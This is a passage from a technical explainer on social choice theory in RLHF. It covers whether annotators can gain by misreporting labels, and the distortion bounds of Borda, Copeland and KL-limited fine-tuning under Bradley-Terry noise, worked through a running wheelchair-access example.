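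- *unilateral* rules, whose outcome depends on only one voter's ranking;
- *duple* rules, which can only ever select one of two fixed options.

The mixing probabilities can't depend on the votes. The converse is easy to prove, since a voter who can't gain by misreporting under any of the component rules can't gain by misreporting under their average.

A unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. For example, it could flip a coin between one voter's top two options. A corollary in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) shows that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that are also Pareto efficient, meaning that they never select an option if there is another that everyone prefers.

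Asking one random annotator to label one random pair of responses fits Gibbard's description. For a fixed annotator and pair, the outcome depends on one person and can only be one of two responses, so this component is both unilateral and duple. The annotator does best by picking the response they prefer. The developers draw the annotator and pair with fixed probabilities, so the whole procedure is strategyproof. It isn't a random dictatorship, because it sometimes returns a response that everyone ranks below another.

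This procedure selects each response with probability proportional to its Borda score. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) lists such lotteries among the strategyproof rules, along with lotteries proportional to Copeland scores. Annotators therefore can't gain by misreporting their preferences under this procedure, although they can under a rule that selects the response with the highest Borda score.

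### A false label that pays

In the earlier example with three responses, 60% of people rank X > Y > Z and 40% rank Y > Z > X. If five annotators with this split each label every pair without mistakes, Y's Borda score is 0.7 and X's is 0.6. If one of X's supporters falsely labels Z as better than Y but answers honestly otherwise, Y's win rate against Z falls from 100% to 80%, which lowers Y's Borda score to 0.6, level with X's.

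| Procedure (even reference policy) | X / Y / Z with honest labels | X / Y / Z with one false label |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% / 40% / 0% | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| One label on one random pair | 40% / 46.7% / 13.3% | 40% / 40% / 20% |
| All labels pooled, λ = 1 | 37.8% / 51.3% / 10.9% | 41.2% / 41.2% / 17.6% |
| All labels pooled, λ = 0.1 | 4.5% / 95.5% / almost 0% | 50% / 50% / 0.01% |

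With a single random label, the lie only moves probability from the liar's second choice, Y, to their last, Z. With pooled labels at λ = 0.1, the same lie makes their first choice, X, eleven times as likely, even though the false label doesn't involve X. At λ = 1, the lie is a gamble worth taking only for someone who values Y less than about a third of the way up from Z to X.

*Distributional Preference Learning* concludes that annotators can have an incentive to misreport, because pooled training follows Borda scores. One label changes very little in a large pool, so a lone annotator has little reason to misreport, but an organized group could have more effect. In a large population with the same 60–40 split, X overtakes Y once just over a third of X's supporters give the false label. Its members would need to know which responses are in contention, though, and a contractor who sees one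 pair at a time usually doesn't.

No such lie exists when there are only two responses, because each label for A makes A more likely at every λ. Pooled training on the running example is therefore strategyproof if annotators make no mistakes. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, since a vote between two options is a duple rule.

An and Du suggest replacing Borda-like averaging with less manipulable rules, such as those that select a response that beats every other by majority whenever one exists. Such a rule would pick X here and remove this incentive to misreport preferences. But by Gibbard's theorem, it can't be strategyproof in general.

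Another option is to require only a weaker form of strategyproofness. Gibbard's definition counts a lie as successful if it raises expected utility for even one utility function that fits the voter's ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) studies a condition under which a lie succeeds only if it raises expected utility for all such functions. Many more rules satisfy this condition, including some that come arbitrarily close to deterministic rules. But it is rather lenient, so the false label at λ = 0.1 wouldn't count as manipulation. That label also raises Z's probability to 0.01%, which makes the lottery worse for someone nearly indifferent between X and Y.

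### What the algorithmic-impact results cover

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about pooled training, but under narrower conditions. In their model each request z offers two responses, and α_z is the difference between the responses' features. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z · θ). Its impact is

ψ(θ) = average over requests of [ α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2) ].

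If person n weights the features by the vector θₙ, their expected gain over a coin flip is θₙ · ψ. The running example uses only one feature, "covers wheelchair access". Wheelchair users give it weight 1 and everyone else gives it −0.05. The impact ψ is the chance of A minus one half, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

A random dictatorship provably has the same expected impact as a rule that averages the votes on each request and returns each response with probability equal to its share. The proof only swaps the order of two averages, one over people and one over requests. Strategyproofness follows because a vote on one request affects nothing else, so nobody gains by voting for the response they like less. A separate majority vote on each request is strategyproof for the same reason.

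A fixed set of weights matches the random dictatorship exactly only if the average of everyone's ideal impact lies strictly inside the set of possible impacts. In the running example, this average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.4, and pooled training earlier found a weight that achieves it, about −2.2. If everybody preferred B, the average would be −0.5, which finite weights can approach but not reach.

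Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled training is strategyproof at λ = 1 if annotators never make mistakes and the model chooses between two responses at a time. In the table above, the false label can still help the annotator at λ = 1 because those policies choose among three responses at once. If each request instead offered two of the three at random, the λ = 1 model would return X, Y and Z exactly as often as following a single random label would, and the false label would only hurt the annotator.

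At λ = 0.1, however, the lie benefits the annotator even with two responses per request. The model would choose X over Y 50% of the time instead of 4.5%, and would still choose Y over Z more than 99.9% of the time. The theorem therefore gives little protection against such lies at the small λ that developers typically use.

Noise also gives annotators a reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that annotators who sometimes make mistakes gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger, and that they always gain more by exaggerating more. In the running example at β = 5, if everyone who slightly prefers B always picked B, the chance that a single label favors A would fall from 49.3% to 9.9%, and the utility ratio would rise from 1.39 to 1.98. Always picking B removes the noise that was protecting the minority, though it is debatable whether consistently naming the response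 you prefer counts as misreporting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that even an exact copy of random dictatorship also has unbounded worst-case distortion in their setting. They estimate how much welfare it ordinarily loses on four datasets of human choices, measuring welfare as the gain over a coin flip and comparing it with that of the best possible policy.

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
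|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment (language model responses) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue (food donations) | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The margin is the gap between the majority's share and the minority's, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80–20 split. If majorities were always right and every request mattered equally, the loss would be one minus the margin, or 40% for Community Alignment. The reported losses are lower, presumably because people agree more when more is at stake.

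The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The fitted preferences predict people's held-out choices with a log loss of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 from assigning 50% to every choice. Errors in the estimated preferences look like disagreement, which inflates the apparent harm. In all four datasets, the strength of a person's preference is inferred from how consistently they chose, so someone who simply answered carefully can appear to have strong preferences.

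### Estimators designed to resist misreporting

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who know who gave each label and estimate separate utilities for each annotator. If the developer chooses the response with the highest total utility, annotators can gain by exaggerating. In one of the paper's examples, the first annotator values only feature 1 and the second values only feature 2. Response a scores 1/2 on both features, while response b scores 3/4 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. Response a wins with a total utility of 1 against 3/4. If the first annotator pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, a's reported total drops to 1/2 and b wins, which raises the first annotator's true utility from 1/2 to 3/4.

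Under a published bound, no strategyproof method with k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof uses an example with a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite. For randomized methods, it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship, which Gibbard's theorem doesn't justify. Picking a person at random and flipping a coin between their top two options is also strategyproof, and it would select the compromise in this example half the time. The bound still seems to hold if the example is changed so that each person has many near-favourites of their own, with the compromise ranked just below them. A strategyproof lottery that treats all options alike can't give a lower position more probability than a higher one, so it would rarely select the compromise.

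Their own estimator, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, settles for approximate strategyproofness. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable.) It works in three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights on the features, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight across annotators, separately for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

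Using the median limits what an annotator can gain by exaggerating. An annotator who wants a positive weight when the median is negative is already above the median, so reporting an even higher weight doesn't move it. This argument requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the gain from misreporting is then at most of order √(d/n), times a factor that depends on how well the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies.

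The welfare guarantee requires many more comparisons per annotator. The loss is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again with a coverage factor on the second term. For the second term to be small, n must be well above k²d, which is 10 million comparisons per annotator with 1,000 annotators and 10 features. The method may need far fewer in practice, since this is only an upper bound on the loss, but it clearly doesn't suit a pipeline that collects one or a few labels per person.

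A bigger problem is that the first term relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows, which holds for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the running example, the mean weight on wheelchair access is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, while the median is −0.05. The estimator would therefore return B every time, however many annotators took part.

### Equal chance and equal influence

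Under random dictatorship, 10% of the population controls 10% of the probability, whatever everyone else wants. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* makes a version of this an axiom, under which misreporting can't raise the probability of a group's favourite above γ₁ × (the group's population share) + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Random dictatorship satisfies the strictest version, with γ₂ = 0. Random assignment gives everyone in the population an equal chance of being asked, and pooled training counts every label on a comparison equally, but neither gives a group influence in proportion to its size.

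In the running example, wheelchair users supply about 10% of the labels under every procedure. If annotators make no mistakes, A has a 10% chance of being chosen with a single label or with many pooled labels at λ = 1. With many pooled labels, this chance falls to 1.2% at λ = 1/2 and to about 3 in 10 billion at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, no user would notice a difference if the wheelchair users had all labelled B instead.

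With a small λ, a group's influence depends mainly on how close the vote is, so it can also be far larger than the group's share of the population. At β = 5 the vote is nearly tied. If wheelchair users answered like everyone else, A would win 43.8% of the labels, and the policy at λ = 0.1 would return A 7.6% of the time. Their actual answers raise A's win rate to 49.3% and the policy's probability of returning A to 43%, so a tenth of the population raises that probability by about 35 percentage points.

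*Distributional Preference Learning* describes a similar minority among the customers of a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, even though low-income customers gave feedback on the same terms as everyone else.

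Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting such people directly, by maximising average utility subject to a minimum for each person. The solution gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the running example, requiring that nobody do worse than under a coin flip forces the policy to flip a coin, because any change hurts somebody. But allowing each person a loss of 0.025 lets the policy always return A. To set such a limit, the developers need to know how much each person stands to lose, and they can't learn that from one label per person.

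## Distortion of a reward model trained on pooled labels

Suppose developers collect unlimited labels, each from a different person, and train without a KL penalty. They then know every win rate exactly, and the policy always returns the response with the highest Borda score. With fairly reliable annotators (β = 5), this response's average utility is less than a third of the best response's in some populations, and at least about a fifth in all of them.

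These figures depend on the model of Gölz and colleagues, in which each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities, each between 0 and 1. The utilities don't have to add up to 1, so a person may care about none of the responses. The developers draw both responses in each comparison from a fixed distribution that gives every response some chance of appearing.

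A finite bound is possible only because annotators make more mistakes when they care less. If they never made mistakes, Borda's distortion would be unbounded with three or more responses, even if each annotator's utilities added up to 1.

### Why exact win rates don't reveal average utility

Caragiannis and Procaccia studied a simpler kind of noise in *Voting almost maximizes social welfare despite limited communication* (2011). In their model, a person's utilities add up to 1, and the person votes for each option with probability equal to its utility. Someone with utilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 votes for the first option 70% of the time. The expected number of votes for an option is then its total utility, so with enough voters the option with the most votes is the one with the highest total utility.

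Pairwise comparisons would work just as well if the probability of a choice rose linearly with the utility gap:

p(a beats b) = 1/2 + k × (u(a) − u(b)), with k at most 1/2.

Averaged over people, the win rate of a against b is 1/2 + k × (AvgUtil(a) − AvgUtil(b)). The response with the highest average utility would therefore have the highest Borda score, and the distortion would be 1. In the running example with k = 1/2, A would win 52.75% of the labels, even though 90% of people slightly prefer B.

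The Bradley-Terry curve is steep for small utility gaps and flattens for large ones. At β = 5, a gap of 1 raises the chance of picking the preferred response by 49.3 percentage points above one half, while a gap of 0.05 raises it by 6.2 points. The first gap is 20 times as large but has only about 8 times the effect, so the slight preference counts about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the very strong one.

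This reverses the result in the running example. Wheelchair users add 4.93 points to A's win rate and all other annotators subtract 5.60, so A loses with 49.34% of the labels.

### From two slopes to a bound

Let H = β/4 be the slope of the curve at a gap of zero, where it is steepest, and let L = σ(β) − 1/2 be its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Their ratio is

H/L = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

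which is 2.53 at β = 5. The linearization lemma of Gölz and colleagues uses these slopes to bound the win rate for any two responses x and y:

L × AvgUtil(x) − H × AvgUtil(y) ≤ p(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ H × AvgUtil(x) − L × AvgUtil(y).

To prove the upper bound, take one person with utility gap t = u(x) − u(y).

- If t is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the person's chance of picking x is at most 1/2 + Ht.
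- If t is negative, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its points at −1 and 0, so the chance is at most 1/2 + Lt.

Since H is at least L and utilities aren't negative, both expressions are at most 1/2 + H × u(x) − L × u(y). Averaging over people gives the upper bound, and swapping x and y gives the lower one. In the running example at β = 5, B's win rate is 0.0066 above one half, and the lemma's upper bound is 0.0069 above.

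When there are only two responses, W and X, and W wins at least half of their comparisons, the lemma gives 0 ≤ H × AvgUtil(W) − L × AvgUtil(X). The average utility of X is therefore at most H/L times that of W, which bounds the distortion by H/L.

With more responses, let W be the response with the highest Borda score and X the best response. Write M for the average utility of a response drawn from the developers' sampling distribution. The proof applies the lemma to the Borda scores of W and X:

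1. The average Borda score is 1/2 (a response drawn against itself counts as half a win), so W's score is at least 1/2. By the lemma, H × AvgUtil(W) ≥ L × M.
2. W's score is also at least as high as X's, so H × AvgUtil(W) − L × M ≥ L × AvgUtil(X) − H × M.
3. Step 1 says that M is at most H/L times AvgUtil(W). Substituting this into step 2 gives AvgUtil(X) / AvgUtil(W) ≤ (H/L)².

The ratio appears twice because W may be worse than the typical response by a factor of H/L, and the typical response may be worse than X by another factor of H/L. Training on a finite number of labels, n, adds an error whose main term shrinks roughly as 1/√n and doubles when the rarest response is half as frequent.

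### Populations on which pooled labels fail

No voting rule can avoid a loss of H/L if each person answers only one comparison and there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population much like the one in the running example. At β = 5, suppose that 11.2% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 88.8% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.05. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every win rate is 1/2.

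The special response has an average utility of 0.112, compared with 0.044 for the others. But every label is a fair coin flip whichever response is special. With m responses, any rule must give at least one of them a probability of at most 1/m, and that one could be the special response. The ratio approaches 2.52 as m grows, and making the majority's preference even weaker raises it to 2.53.

With few responses, guessing does fairly well. A coin flip between two responses has a ratio of at most 1.43 on populations of this kind, and a random choice among ten has at most 2.20. A reward model trained on pooled labels doesn't guess. If the vote tips very slightly towards the worse of two responses, the policy always returns it, so the ratio reaches 2.53 with only two responses. (A maximal lottery never does worse than H/L, however many responses there are. If people answer several comparisons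 each, the argument no longer covers every rule, but it still covers Borda.)

Borda can do considerably worse than H/L when there are three responses. The following population, based on the construction by Gölz and colleagues, shows how at β = 10:

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.26% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90.98% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
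| Average | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.0095 |

Y ties with both X and W, and X beats W 52% of the time. If the developers sample all three equally often, X has the highest Borda score. But if nearly all comparisons involve Y, all three scores are close to one half, and a tiny increase in W's appeal gives W the highest score, even though X is eight times as good as W on average.

Near-duplicates can cause the same problem under uniform sampling. Suppose there are 20 almost identical wordings of Y, and the largest group values W at 0.011 instead of 0.01. W then has the highest Borda score, even though X is 7.3 times as good as W. The near-duplicates are realistic, but the rest of this population is contrived.

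For general β, the construction gives a lower bound on Borda's distortion of

(H/L) × (1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2) / L),

where γ is the first group's utility gap between Y and X (0.29 in the table), chosen to make the bound as large as possible. It always exceeds H/L, and for large β it is close to β, or twice H/L.

### A tighter bound for Borda and Copeland

The squared bound grows as β²/4, while the worst known populations give a ratio of about β. Alipour and Goyal closed most of this gap in 2026 by proving that Borda's distortion is at most 2H/L, which is

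β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The earlier proof applies the lemma separately to W and X, and loses information about the responses they face. The new proof compares both with an imaginary response that is worth nothing to anyone. Let z(y) be the probability that this worthless response would beat y. The slopes of the curve then imply two things:

- W beats y with probability at most z(y) + H × AvgUtil(W).
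- X beats y with probability at least z(y) + L × (AvgUtil(X) − AvgUtil(y)).

W's Borda score is at least as high as X's. Averaging over y cancels the z terms and leaves H × AvgUtil(W) ≥ L × (AvgUtil(X) − M). Step 1 of the earlier proof gave H × AvgUtil(W) ≥ L × M. Adding the two inequalities removes M and gives the new bound, 2H × AvgUtil(W) ≥ L × AvgUtil(X).

Copeland's rule, which picks the response with the most majority wins, has the same upper bound. If a Copeland winner W loses to X, then W beats or ties with some Y that beats or ties with X. The argument above then works with Y in place of the average response. Alipour and Goyal also show that Copeland's distortion is close to β when β is large. They use three groups much like those in the table, but adjust the margins so that W beats Y, Y beats X and X beats W. Each response then has one win, and a fixed tie-breaking order selects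 W.

| Bound on distortion | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every rule (one comparison per person, many responses) | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Lower bound for Borda | 1.12 | 3.48 | 8.03 |
| Original upper bound for Borda | 1.17 | 6.42 | 25.0 |
| 2026 upper bound for Borda and Copeland | 2.16 | 5.07 | 10.0 |

The squared bound is tighter than the newer one for noisier annotators, those with β below about 3.8. The squared bound also holds for Copeland, because W is at most H/L times worse than Y, and Y is at most H/L times worse than X.

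Some loss beyond H/L seems hard to avoid for a rule that always returns a single response. Alipour and Goyal consider deterministic rules that use only the pairwise margins, rounded to some fixed precision. For large β, these rules all have distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for the best lottery. The proof uses a majority cycle of three responses in which the rounded margins are all equal, so they don't show which response is the bad one.

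None of the upper bounds depends on the number of responses, which is an advantage of pooling comparisons rather than favourites. Suppose there are 101 responses and β = 5. For 1.7% of people, W has a utility of 1 and every other response has 0, while for everyone else W has 0 and the other 100 responses have 1. If each person names a favourite, the majority splits its votes 100 ways and W narrowly comes first, although each of the other responses has 58 times W's average utility. Under Borda or Copeland this ratio could never exceed 5.07, and here both would choose one of the other responses.

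Pooling also improves on a single label when there are many responses. At β = 5, one label on a uniformly random pair has distortion m with m responses, so pooled training has a better guarantee when there are six or more. With two responses, the guarantee for pooled training is 2.53, which is worse than the single label's 2.

The same analysis applies to leaderboards such as LMArena's, which rank language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. Here a "response" is a language model, and a "person" is a random visitor with a random prompt. The analysis holds even when prompts occur only once, because every vote belongs to one large election. At β = 5, the top-ranked model could have less than a third of another model's average utility. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, since unbalanced sampling can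 increase this loss.

### The running example with unlimited labels

Since A narrowly loses the vote at β = 5, the policy always returns B, for a utility ratio of 2.22 instead of the 1.39 from a single random label. The result depends on β in a rather abrupt way:

| β | A's share of labels | Ratio, one label | Ratio, unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.6% | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 50.3% | 1.38 | 1.00 |
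| 5 | 49.3% | 1.39 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 44.0% | 1.45 | 2.22 |
| 50 | 16.8% | 1.84 | 2.22 |

Pooled training returns the better response, A, when β is below about 4.35, because the wheelchair users then outweigh everyone else, and always returns the worse one when β is higher. At β = 5, A would still win if the share of wheelchair users were slightly larger, above 11.2%.

Noisier annotators are therefore better for the minority here, if there are enough labels. At β = 2, about 4,000 labels give A a 97.5% chance of winning the majority. At β = 0.1, the same chance takes about half a million labels, because A's true win rate is only 50.14%. Noise helps the minority only if it depends on how much people care. Inattentive annotators who choose at random don't change which response has the majority, so B still wins at β = 5.

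### Whether the worst case is informative

In the bad populations, nearly everyone who cares a lot wants one response, nearly everyone who barely cares wants the other, and the vote is almost tied. If strengths of preference had the same distribution on both sides, the majority would always pick the better response. This structure is peculiar but not absurd, since accessibility features, as in the running example, often matter greatly to a few people and very little to the rest.

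Alipour and Goyal raise a different objection to their own framework. Annotators respond to differences between utilities, but distortion is a ratio. Suppose everyone gives one response a utility of 0.02 and another 0.001. The first has 20 times the utility, but at β = 5 it wins only 52.4% of the labels because the difference is hard to notice. It is debatable whether picking the second would be a serious failure. In the metric version, voters compare ratios of distances, which avoids this mismatch but requires preferences to behave like distances.

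The objection applies to the lower bound for every rule. The bound's ratio reaches H/L only in the limit where the majority's utilities go to zero. The minority must then shrink too to keep the vote tied, so the average utility of every response goes to zero, and so does the loss.

Absolute loss is a more useful measure than the worst-case ratio. With two responses, the largest loss in average utility from a majority vote is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 5 and 0.32 at β = 10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never exceeds 0.5 at any β. The largest loss at β = 5 occurs when 42% of people have a utility gap of 1 and the other 58% have a gap of 0.35 in the opposite direction. That population looks much more like an ordinary disagreement than the one with the highest ratio. The worst-case ratio exaggerates the problem, but a loss of a fifth of the scale is still substantial.

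### Which β is realistic

Gölz and colleagues suggest that β can be chosen from how often people pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1. At a rate of about 1%, β = log(99) ≈ 4.60 and the distortion guarantee for maximal lotteries, H/L, is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. For Borda, and so for ordinary reward modelling, the distortion at this β is between 3.15 and 4.69.

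The estimate is sensitive to the assumed error rate. An error rate of 10% gives β ≈ 2.2 and H/L ≈ 1.37, while 0.1% gives β ≈ 6.9 and H/L ≈ 3.46.

A more serious problem is that mistakes on clear-cut comparisons are weak evidence about the part of the choice curve that matters most. H is the slope at a gap of zero, so it depends on how reliably people act on very slight preferences. Suppose annotators press the wrong button 1% of the time and otherwise follow a Bradley-Terry model with β = 50. They still make mistakes 1% of the time when the gap is 1, but the steepest slope of their choice curve is 25 times its average slope. With these slopes, the same argument gives a worst-case ratio of 25 for two responses instead of 2.34.

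At β = 4.60, an annotator with a utility gap of 0.05 picks their preferred response only 56% of the time. That is believable for two itineraries of nearly equal quality, but less so for a mild, settled taste, such as a preference for bullet points, which an annotator may apply consistently without caring much about it. Such preferences are the most damaging to pooled training because they produce reliable votes even though the outcome has very little effect on the annotator's welfare.

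### Utilities built from features

Another way to limit distortion is to assume more about the utilities. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) represents each response by d features and each person by d weights, and a person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. A response's features are non-negative and add up to 1, and the same is true of a person's weights. Every person's weights must also be a mixture of the available responses' features. These assumptions guarantee that everyone's favourite response has a utility of at least 1/d.

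The resulting bounds depend on the number of features, d, not the number of responses. This matters for text because the number of possible responses is enormous, and adding a reworded copy of a response leaves d unchanged. If the features are known, the best lottery has distortion of order √d. For deterministic rules, the best possible distortion lies between order d² and order d³. The d³ guarantee comes from a rule that finds the response with the highest value on each feature and holds a vote for favourites among them. Random dictatorship also has distortion of at most order d³, even though it ignores the features.

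These results don't directly improve the bounds for pooled labels, because Ge and colleagues assume that people rank the responses truthfully and without mistakes. Such rankings contain no information about strength of preference, and the Borda bound needs that information to avoid depending on the number of responses or features. Even when utilities are linear in features, choice probabilities are not linear in utilities, so slight preferences still count for too much.

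Requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1 lowers the ratio because it rules out people who get almost nothing from any response. In the running example, keeping the 90% group's gap of 0.05 now means setting their utilities to 0.475 for A and 0.525 for B. The average utilities become 0.5275 for A and 0.4725 for B, so always returning B has a ratio of 1.12 instead of 2.22. Across all populations with two responses, the worst ratio at β = 5 falls from 2.53 to 1.54. The largest absolute loss is still 0.21, since the assumption sets a minimum for total utility but leaves the possible gaps unchanged.

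## Distortion of a fine-tuned policy kept close to its starting model

The distortion bounds for pooled labels assume that training can move all the policy's probability to the top-scoring response. Developers normally keep the policy close to the reference policy, which may prevent this. The outcome then depends on how the scores rank the remaining responses, and this ranking can be much worse than the bounds suggest.

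### The best policy within reach

Gölz and colleagues set a limit τ on the KL divergence from the reference policy. They compare the trained policy with the best policy that obeys the same limit:

dist = sup of [ max AvgUtil(π) over all π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ ] / AvgUtil(trained policy),

where the supremum runs over populations, reference policies and values of τ.

Comparing the fine-tuned policy with the best response overall would mostly measure the effect of the limit τ on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy returns the best response once in a million requests and splits the rest evenly between two others. With τ = log 2 (about 0.69), no permitted policy returns the best response more than about 7% of the time. This bound would hold even for a developer who knew everyone's utilities, so the voting rule doesn't cause it.

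In the running example with an even reference policy, a KL limit of τ = 0.1 allows at most 72% probability on either response. The best permitted policy returns A 72% of the time and has an average utility of 0.0846. Pooled training at β = 5 returns B 72% of the time and has an average utility of 0.0604. The ratio of these utilities is 1.40, compared with 2.22 without the limit. With two responses, a KL limit cannot make the ratio worse, because it stops the policy from moving all the way to the wrong response.

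Developers usually set a penalty weight λ instead of a limit τ on KL divergence, but a policy that is optimal for some λ is also optimal for the limit equal to its own KL divergence from the reference policy. Any upper bound on distortion therefore applies to penalized training too, but it compares the policy only with others that are no further from the reference policy. If λ is very large, the policy hardly moves and the bound guarantees little. This is why Gölz and colleagues keep τ fixed in their definition. Otherwise, a method that always returned the reference policy would have a distortion of 1.

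### A popular response that the model almost never gives

With three responses, a KL limit can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in β. The following population adapts the example of Gölz and colleagues to β = 5:

| | X | W | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Share of sampled candidates | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
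| Reference policy | almost 50% | almost 50% | almost 0% |

The developers draw both candidates in a comparison independently from the fourth row. Their data therefore contain 198 comparisons of X with Y for each comparison of X with W. X and W nearly always lose to Y, but W loses slightly less often:

| | Chance that the 97% pick it over Y | Chance that the 3% pick it over Y | Overall win rate against Y |
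|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.80% | 50% | 3.24% |
| W | 0.67% | 99.3% | 3.63% |

The 97% prefer X to W by 0.2, but this preference barely affects their comparisons with Y. They rate Y so far above both that the Bradley-Terry curve is almost flat, and X beats Y only 1.1 percentage points more often than W does. Among the minority, W beats Y 49 points more often than X does. Weighted by group size, the minority adds 1.48 points to W's lead over X and the majority subtracts 1.10.

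The reward model then scores W about 0.05 higher than X, so it predicts that W beats X 51% of the time, when the true figure is 29%. Direct comparisons between X and W would reveal the error, but they are too rare to affect the fit much.

Without a KL limit this mistake would be harmless, because Y has by far the highest score and is also the best response. Here the reference policy is split evenly between X and W, so the fine-tuned policy cannot choose Y. A KL limit of log 2 is just enough to let it put all its probability on X or W, and RLHF chooses W. The average utility is then 0.03 instead of the 0.194 that X would give, a ratio of 6.5. Without a KL limit, the ratio cannot exceed 5.07 for any population at this β.

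Gölz and colleagues get exponential growth by making the minority smaller as β rises. The minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), and the majority gives X a utility of 1/β. X's average utility is then e^β/(10β) times W's, which is about 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and 2.4 million at β = 20. In their full proof, all responses are sampled equally often, but they include at least 4e^β copies of Y, or about 600 at β = 5.

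The absolute loss in the example is always below 1/β, so it shrinks as the ratio becomes very large. However, a small change to the example makes both the loss and the ratio large. Suppose β = 10, the majority gives X a utility of 0.5, and the minority is 2% of people. If nearly all comparisons involve Y, W still gets a higher score than X. The average utilities are 0.49 for X and 0.02 for W, so the policy loses almost half of the utility scale.

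### How rare the popular response has to be

The table for β = 5 said that the reference policy returns Y "almost 0%" of the time, and the result is very sensitive to what that means. Y's score is more than 3 points above the other two, while W's is only 0.05 above X's. If RLHF can reach Y at all, it uses much of its KL limit to do so, and this raises average utility. For the same population and τ = log 2, the optimal policy for the fitted scores is:

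| Reference probability of Y | X | W | Y | Ratio to the best permitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 42.8% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 1.3 |
| 10^(−40) | 21.8% | 77.6% | 0.6% | 2.7 |
| 10^(−100) | 3.7% | 96.2% | 0.07% | 5.3 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.5 |

The general proof requires a reference probability below e^(−2e^β), which is about 10^(−129) at β = 5. Y has to be that rare across all its wordings combined, while X and W each make up half of the model's output. A single exact wording of a long answer can easily be that improbable, but a model that gives some version of Y once in a million requests is far from the bad case.

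### When the comparisons come from the model itself

Gölz and colleagues point out that their example relies on a large gap between the responses in the data and the responses the model gives. They leave open what happens when the developers sample candidates from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper at ICML 2026, take up this question. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.)

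They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off scores outside a set range. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty, distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors. This is both an upper and a lower bound, so a mismatch between the data and the reference policy causes some unavoidable loss. With no mismatch, distortion is of order β. Since the general lower bound is about β/2, RLHF is then optimal up to a constant factor.

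In the example at β = 5, if responses were sampled from the reference policy, nearly every comparison between different responses would be between X and W. X wins 71% of these, so the model would order the two correctly.

Taking the logarithm greatly reduces the effect of ordinary mismatches. If the data contain Y 99% of the time and the reference policy returns it once in a million requests, the ratio is about a million but its logarithm is only 14. In the proof of exponential distortion, the logarithm is at least about 2e^β, so a bound of order β × B is also exponential in β, and the two papers don't contradict each other. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF has no good guarantee if the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, and Oko and colleagues show how the loss depends on the size of the mismatch. The second result seems more relevant to practice, and the plain-language summary of *Distortion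 of AI Alignment Revisited* also concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The favourable result still allows substantial losses. A bound "of order β" leaves a constant factor unspecified, which matters when β is only 5. The bound also applies to clipped rewards, so it may not hold for a pipeline without clipping. Developers who sample both candidates from the model they are about to tune satisfy the matching condition, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' responses may not.

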